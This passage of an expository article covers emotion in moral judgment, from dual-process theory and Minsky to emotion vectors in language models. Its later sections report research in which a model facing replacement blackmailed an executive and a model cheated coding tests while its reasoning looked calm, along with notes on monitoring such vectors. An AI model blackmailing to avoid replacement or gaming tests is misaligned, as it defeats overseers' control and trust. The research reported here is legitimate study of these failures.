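A related dispute matters more for machines. If all moral judgments involve some emotion, utilitarian reasoning is not an emotion-free alternative. The encyclopedia article *Dual process theory (moral psychology)* reports that Greene answered that the emotions behind deontological judgments are like alarms, while those behind utilitarian ones are more like a currency, and that Berker thought this lacked empirical support. If Greene is right, even a machine that only weighed outcomes would need some equivalent of this currency, because it would have to value lives before it could compare them.

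Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, questions whether "utilitarian" answers are utilitarian in any deeper sense. In four studies published in 2015, he and his colleagues compared people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with their other attitudes. People who more often approved of sacrificing one person did not show more impartial concern for strangers in need. They were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business, scored higher on psychopathic traits and gave less to charity. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* offers the explanation that such answers can come from either stronger control over emotion or weaker emotion.

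In 2018, Greene, Paul Conway and other colleagues replied with a study that added dilemmas in which the harm would not produce a better outcome. This let them estimate concern for outcomes separately from aversion to harm. Antisocial traits were associated mainly with weak aversion to harm, while concern for outcomes was associated with other signs of moral concern. The two findings are compatible, and together they imply that a machine's verdict on the footbridge case is a poor guide to its values. The machine might approve of pushing because it cares about the five people who would be saved or because it is indifferent to the one who would die.

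The claim that emotion is fast and reasoning slow has held up less well. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer to each dilemma and then for a considered one. In about 87% of cases where the considered answer was utilitarian, the immediate answer had been utilitarian too. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene conceded that De Neys had made a compelling case against competing fast and slow processes. Mainly because of studies of brain damage, he still thinks the dilemmas engage distinct emotional and rational processes, but he says the theory "needs revision".

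Some of those studies found opposite effects, as Greene's view would predict. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes. Unlike vmPFC patients, who approve of utilitarian options more often than healthy people do, these patients approved of them less often, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal.

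Quinlan and Cohen doubt that any such result could refute the theory. Researchers treat an answer they label "utilitarian" as the product of utilitarian reasoning, but someone could give the same answer by mistake or for another reason. They also object that the theory has no account of how the two processes compete, so its defenders can explain almost any result afterwards.

### Cached values and forward planning

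In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed versions of the theory that specify its computations, which should make it easier to test and to implement in a machine. Both used two methods from reinforcement learning. A model-free system stores a value for each kind of action based on how such actions have turned out before, much as the card-playing program stored a number for each deck. A model-based system uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of each option and then compares them.

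On this account, pushing people has a bad cached value because it has led to injury, distress and punishment since childhood, while pulling a lever has no such history. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could produce the usual verdicts. Each death counts as −1 in planning, so doing nothing scores −5 because five people die. The program then adds the planned and cached values.

| Case | Planned value of acting | Cached value of acting | Total for acting | Total for doing nothing | Choice |
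|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 | Act |
| Footbridge | −1 | −6 | −7 | −5 | Do nothing |
| Footbridge, cached value halved | −1 | −3 | −4 | −5 | Act |

The last row gives the answer that vmPFC patients gave more often than other people. The model also fits their ordinary answers about abandoning a baby, because forward planning counts against that too. The brain may not simply add the two values, but the theory does not depend on it doing so.

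Cushman and colleagues had found some support for cached values in 2012, when they asked people to perform pretend harms, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter. The participants knew nobody would be hurt, yet their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same thing. They seemed to be averse to the action itself rather than to any result they expected.

A machine can implement both systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, combined learned estimates of good moves and positions with a search through possible continuations. A care robot could learn a strong negative value for restraining people and also predict what would happen if it did not restrain someone about to fall. It would then have something that works like an aversion to harm, although someone would still have to decide how to score the outcomes.

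The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that Greene's camera analogy makes affect look too rigid. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that affect is itself a learning system, which continually updates its estimates of value and risk from experience. Reluctance to push the man might therefore draw on social knowledge, such as what sort of person could bring himself to do it. Railton later suggested that artificial agents might learn a similar sensitivity to morally relevant features of situations.

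If he is right, the important question about the robot's gut reactions is what it learned them from. The same applies to people, since someone who grows up among bigots may learn bigoted intuitions efficiently.

### Emotional language and the verdicts of language models

Language models learn from text in which people express emotions and pass moral judgments, often together. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested whether adding an emotion to a story changes a model's verdict. They took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each situation twice, once with a positive emotion and once with a negative one. For example, "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became something the narrator did "feeling joy" or "feeling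 remorse". Seven other language models rated every version from 1, a clear moral violation, to 7, entirely acceptable or praiseworthy.

Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, a small model, whose ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24. Two models rated the negative versions slightly higher than the originals, and Gemini-3-Flash rated the positive versions slightly lower. Remorse, though negative, made actions more acceptable, and relief, though positive, made them less acceptable.

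Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differed by a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to buy dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. Adding the same emotion to all four claims in a group led models to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 3% to 20% of groups, depending on the model and the emotion. These reversals are better evidence of error than the shifts on the Reddit stories, where the emotion can be morally relevant. Cutting a teenager off from the internet out of anger, for instance, is arguably worse than doing it out of love.

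Larger models generally shifted less. The average shift for positive emotions was 0.92 points in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 0.47 in the one with 70 billion. Size could be the reason, but these models also differ in generation and training.

For comparison, four people rated all three versions of 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average ratings rose by 0.20 points with positive emotions and by 0.25 with negative ones, and only one of the four showed the pattern typical of the models. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' bias. Four people are too few to establish that, and each of them saw every version, so they could have noticed what had changed.

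The experiment measures how sensitive a model is to emotion described in the prompt. It does not test whether the model needs affect of its own to judge well, and a model could be swayed by the word "remorse" without any process that works like remorse. To test that, researchers would have to change something inside the model while keeping the story the same. They can do this with emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that represent emotion concepts.

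## Minsky's ways of thinking and emotion-like states in AI

Twenty years before researchers could strengthen an emotion concept inside a language model, Marvin Minsky (2008) proposed that an emotion, in a machine as in a person, might be one of the mind's many ways of thinking. He complained that people treat thinking as simple and logical, and emotion as a mysterious extra, like colour added to a black-and-white picture.

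### Anger and the Critic-Selector model

Minsky (2005), in *Falling in Love*, a draft of the first chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, describes the mind as hundreds or thousands of "resources", a term he uses loosely for anything from recognising a pattern to making a plan. Each major emotional state comes from switching some resources on and others off. Anger switches on resources for reacting fast and hard and switches off those for caution. Infatuation switches off those for noticing a lover's faults.

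In Minsky's Critic-Selector model, which he develops in *Thinking* (2005), a draft of chapter 7, a Critic recognises a type of problem and a Selector switches on a way of thinking suited to it. One Critic might trigger reasoning by analogy when a problem looks familiar, and another might trigger a cry for help when every method has failed. Critics can also respond to trouble inside the mind, such as repeating the same thoughts without progress, whereas a reflex ties an event in the world to a fixed action.

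Suppose a nurse has phoned the duty doctor three times about a resident in pain, and each time the doctor has promised to call back. A Critic detects that the same approach keeps failing and activates the Selector for anger, which makes the nurse faster, more forceful and more persistent, but less tactful. On the fourth call, the nurse hears "I'll see what I can do" as a brush-off and refuses to hang up. If anger also activates other Selectors, the change spreads further, in what Minsky calls a cascade. Anger may get the resident treated, but it may also stop the nurse from asking whether the doctor is busy with someone sicker.

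Several Critics can respond at once. Minsky expected simple policies, such as following the strongest Critic or the one with the most specific advice, to fail in complex situations, so he added higher-level Critics that correct the choices of lower ones. People also gain some control over the switching as they grow up. Minsky describes an infant who threw himself backwards in a tantrum at every setback. A few weeks later, when the child felt a rage coming on, he ran somewhere soft before collapsing.

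Minsky argued for the model mainly from everyday examples like these, so it is more useful as a design for a mind than as a tested theory of the brain. It also gives the body a smaller role than Damasio does. Minsky thought an angry face warns other people and sends signals back to the brain that keep the anger going, so the body serves as a kind of external memory. A machine could presumably store its state in ordinary memory instead.

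### Elliot's missing Critics

Damasio suggested that reduced emotion contributed to Elliot's failure to make decisions. Minsky considered the opposite possibility, that Elliot's inability to decide had reduced his emotions.

When asked to sort documents, Elliot might spend a whole day reading one of them, or wondering whether to file by date, size or subject. Most people would soon become impatient and pick a method. In Minsky's account, the surgery may have damaged the Critics that detect this kind of trouble, or the connections to and from them. Elliot would then carry on with the task long after it had stopped being useful. He would also seem emotionally flat, because nothing would set off the cascades that other people recognise as impatience or frustration.

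Minsky's suggestion is a more specific version of Sloman's objection that one injury could impair both emotion and decisions. He offered it as a possibility and did not test it. It fits Damasio's experiment with disturbing pictures fairly well, because the patients could still produce a skin response but the pictures alone no longer triggered it.

If Minsky was right, an engineer who wanted to avoid building a machine as indecisive as Elliot would start with Critics. A care robot, for example, would need to detect that it had spent ten minutes choosing between two equally good routes, and have some way to stop deliberating.

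### How pride and shame teach goals

In *Attachments and Goals*, Minsky (2005) uses the example of Carol, a child trying to fill a cup with mud, to distinguish learning how to get something from learning what to want. This is the part of the book closest to moral learning.

| What happens | What Carol feels | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| A fork fails and a spoon works | Disappointment, then satisfaction | Which method to use |
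| A stranger scolds her | Fear | To avoid the place |
| Her mother scolds her | Shame | That the goal was a bad one |
| Her mother praises her | Pride | That the goal was worth having |

Minsky calls the people who can change a child's goals in this way "imprimers". They are the people the child has become attached to, usually including her parents. He suggests that evolution restricted this power to them because otherwise strangers could change a child's goals by praising her. Later, the child learns to predict how an absent imprimer would react, and this ability becomes what people call a conscience. If she gains enough control over the process, she can praise or blame herself and eventually replace some of the values she grew up with.

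Minsky knew of no brain research that had identified this mechanism, and he conceded that strangers' compliments affect people too. Still, the distinction shows a limit of the card-playing program described earlier, which could learn which deck to choose but not whether winning money was worth pursuing. A machine that learned goals as Carol does would need to be able to revise them and to tell whose approval should count. Otherwise, a relative who praised the care robot for hiding a tablet in a resident's food might teach it that deception was a good goal. Even a robot that learned only from its imprimers could learn bad values from them.

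Minsky's account supports giving machines control states that change what they notice, how they reason and which goals they pursue. A machine could have these states without feeling ashamed. The account does not support adding a separate emotion module, because Minsky saw no clear line between emotional states and other ways of thinking.

### Feelings in the LIDA model

*A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) explains what affect would do in LIDA, Franklin's model in which coalitions of information compete for attention.

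LIDA takes in information from its surroundings and its internal state. Its perceptual memory recognises objects and situations and links them to "feeling nodes". Each node is always positive or always negative, though its strength varies. Wallach and colleagues call these nodes feelings, but a node is a stored value and need not involve conscious experience.

LIDA's feeling nodes strengthen the coalitions they belong to, so a coalition that includes a frightened face is more likely to win the competition. When LIDA broadcasts the winning coalition, that coalition's feeling nodes also strengthen the possible actions associated with them, and the system selects one action to carry out.

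Harder decisions take many such cycles. Wallach and colleagues imagine an employee who is tempted to copy expensive software from work onto a home computer. One small program proposes copying it, which starts a timer. Another objects that this would be stealing, which stops the timer. A third supports the proposal on the grounds that the employee would use the software mostly for work, which restarts the timer. If the timer runs out before another objection, LIDA will normally act on the proposal. The programs weaken each time they win attention, and the timer gets shorter with each restart, so the process cannot go on indefinitely.

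If the same rule keeps coming up, LIDA can attach negative feeling nodes to copying software without a licence. These nodes would suppress a proposal to copy the software before any debate began, much as a negative cached value makes people reluctant to push someone off a footbridge.

The competition selects for strength rather than moral importance, so a strong temptation can outlast a weak but correct objection. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that LIDA is morally neutral in itself and that an agent built on it might act on strong impulses without considering other people. They also leave open whether a number can do everything a bodily feeling does.

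Only parts of LIDA were running in 2010. An earlier version, IDA, assigned US sailors to new posts. LIDA had no theory of mind, and its designers had not yet implemented the process by which it would monitor its own deliberations. The moral decision-maker was a proposal, so it provides no evidence that affect would have improved a machine's conduct.

### Scheutz's dilemma

Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher at Tufts University, asks what such machines would do to the people who live with them. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, he argues that robots can cause harm whether or not they have affect.

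Suppose a robot helps an elderly woman out of bed and she winces. If it shows no reaction, she may conclude that it does not care. If it only pretends to care, she may become attached to a machine that has no attachment to her and could exploit hers. If it has genuine, human-like affect, it may be able to suffer.

Scheutz thinks building robots with genuine affect is the lesser evil. He doubts that designers can stop people from becoming attached to robots, since people ascribe intentions even to robot vacuum cleaners, and affect would at least make a two-way relationship possible. This would protect people from one-sided attachments by creating new beings that can suffer, which is a serious drawback. Metzinger, who proposes a moratorium, makes the opposite judgment.

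Scheutz thinks affect might help a machine make ethical decisions when there is too little time to calculate every consequence, or when a situation arises that its designers did not foresee. He does not claim that affect is necessary for ethical decisions, or that it guarantees good ones. A machine with affect could still decide on purely rational grounds, and its affective responses could be selfish or disordered.

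His dilemma is less severe if an affect-like process can guide a machine's conduct without being felt. Researchers can now study such processes directly in language models.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that emotion concepts inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence what it does. They began with 171 words for emotion concepts, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character with that emotion.

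The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns common in neutral text, and the result was that emotion's vector.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

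To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's internal activity, a technique called steering. They first had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points. On the usual chess scale, this means that in an evenly matched pair, the model would go from choosing the activity half the time to choosing it about 77% of the time. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

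The blackmail test has more moral weight. Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a scenario in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, while steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

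Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. This resembles Minsky's description of anger as a state that increases aggression and reduces careful planning. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, which suggests that an emotion-like state can restrain a model as well as push it towards harm.

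Anthropic found a similar pattern in coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The "desperate" vector grew more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests but not work in general. Steering with "desperate" increased such cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. In some cases, the model cheated with the "desperate" vector active while its reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of desperation.

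These experiments show that a machine can acquire emotion-like states without a body, and that these states can change morally relevant conduct for better or worse. The model learned them by predicting human writing, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. A defender of Damasio could reply that the model still depends on what human writers learned through having bodies.

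Steering shows that an emotion vector can influence a decision. The experiments do not show that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it does. The experiments also do not show that good conduct requires these states. To test whether good conduct depends on the vectors, researchers would have to remove them without damaging anything else, a more selective change than most brain injuries cause.

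### Attempts to repeat the work

Researchers outside Anthropic have looked for the same effects in models that anyone can download. *Gemotions* describes a replication in Google's Gemma 4 31B with 171,000 stories. The vectors had a similar structure, with positive and negative emotions at opposite ends of the main dimension.

The effect on blackmail was much weaker. Gemma blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. With only 100 runs in each condition, even the nine-point gap between adding and subtracting "calm" could be due to chance. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, but it doesn't explain why adding "calm" produced nothing like the drop to 0% in Claude. The steering may have been weaker in Gemma.

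*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. However, when Anthropic's method of subtracting the average was applied to the models' raw activity, it did not order the emotions from positive to negative in any of them. Steering also made one Qwen model produce Chinese text and a Gemma model produce emoji. Some effects of steering may therefore come from disruption that has little to do with emotion.

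So far, the evidence that other models have emotion vectors is stronger than the evidence that these vectors control serious misconduct.

### Whether the vectors are emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how the mind deals with it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They think Claude's vectors partly do the interpreting but not the reorganising. A vector changes what the model is likely to write, as any other feature of the context would, but the model processes each step in the same fixed way.

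They add that the same emotion produces different brain activity in different people and situations, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear means than fear itself. This point is less convincing, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single vector for fear even if the individual instances varied widely.

Their demand for reorganisation is close to Minsky's definition of emotion, and Claude meets that demand only in part. The "desperate" vector rose over a series of failures and subsided when the tests passed, which looks like an emotional episode. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage. If the model writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent her grief. The model can look back at emotions represented earlier in the text, but the researchers found no lasting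 activity that amounts to a mood of the model's own. The vectors serve some of the functions of emotion, so they count as an affect-like process, but it is doubtful that they are emotions in Minsky's sense.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the possibility that the vectors represent types of situation. The "desperate" vector, for example, might represent having few options and little time. Anthropic has suggested monitoring the vectors for early signs of misconduct, but if they track situations, a monitor could miss dangerous behaviour in unremarkable circumstances. The paper proposes comparing how well emotion vectors and other tools for examining a model's internal activity explain the same episodes of misconduct.

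*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that language models have a genuine, if limited, form of emotional organisation, but denies that this gives them an emotional character. In a care robot, such a character may matter more than any single emotion. A vector for compassion might help the robot respond gently to one frightened resident, but it would also need to treat the next resident well, even if that resident shouted at it.
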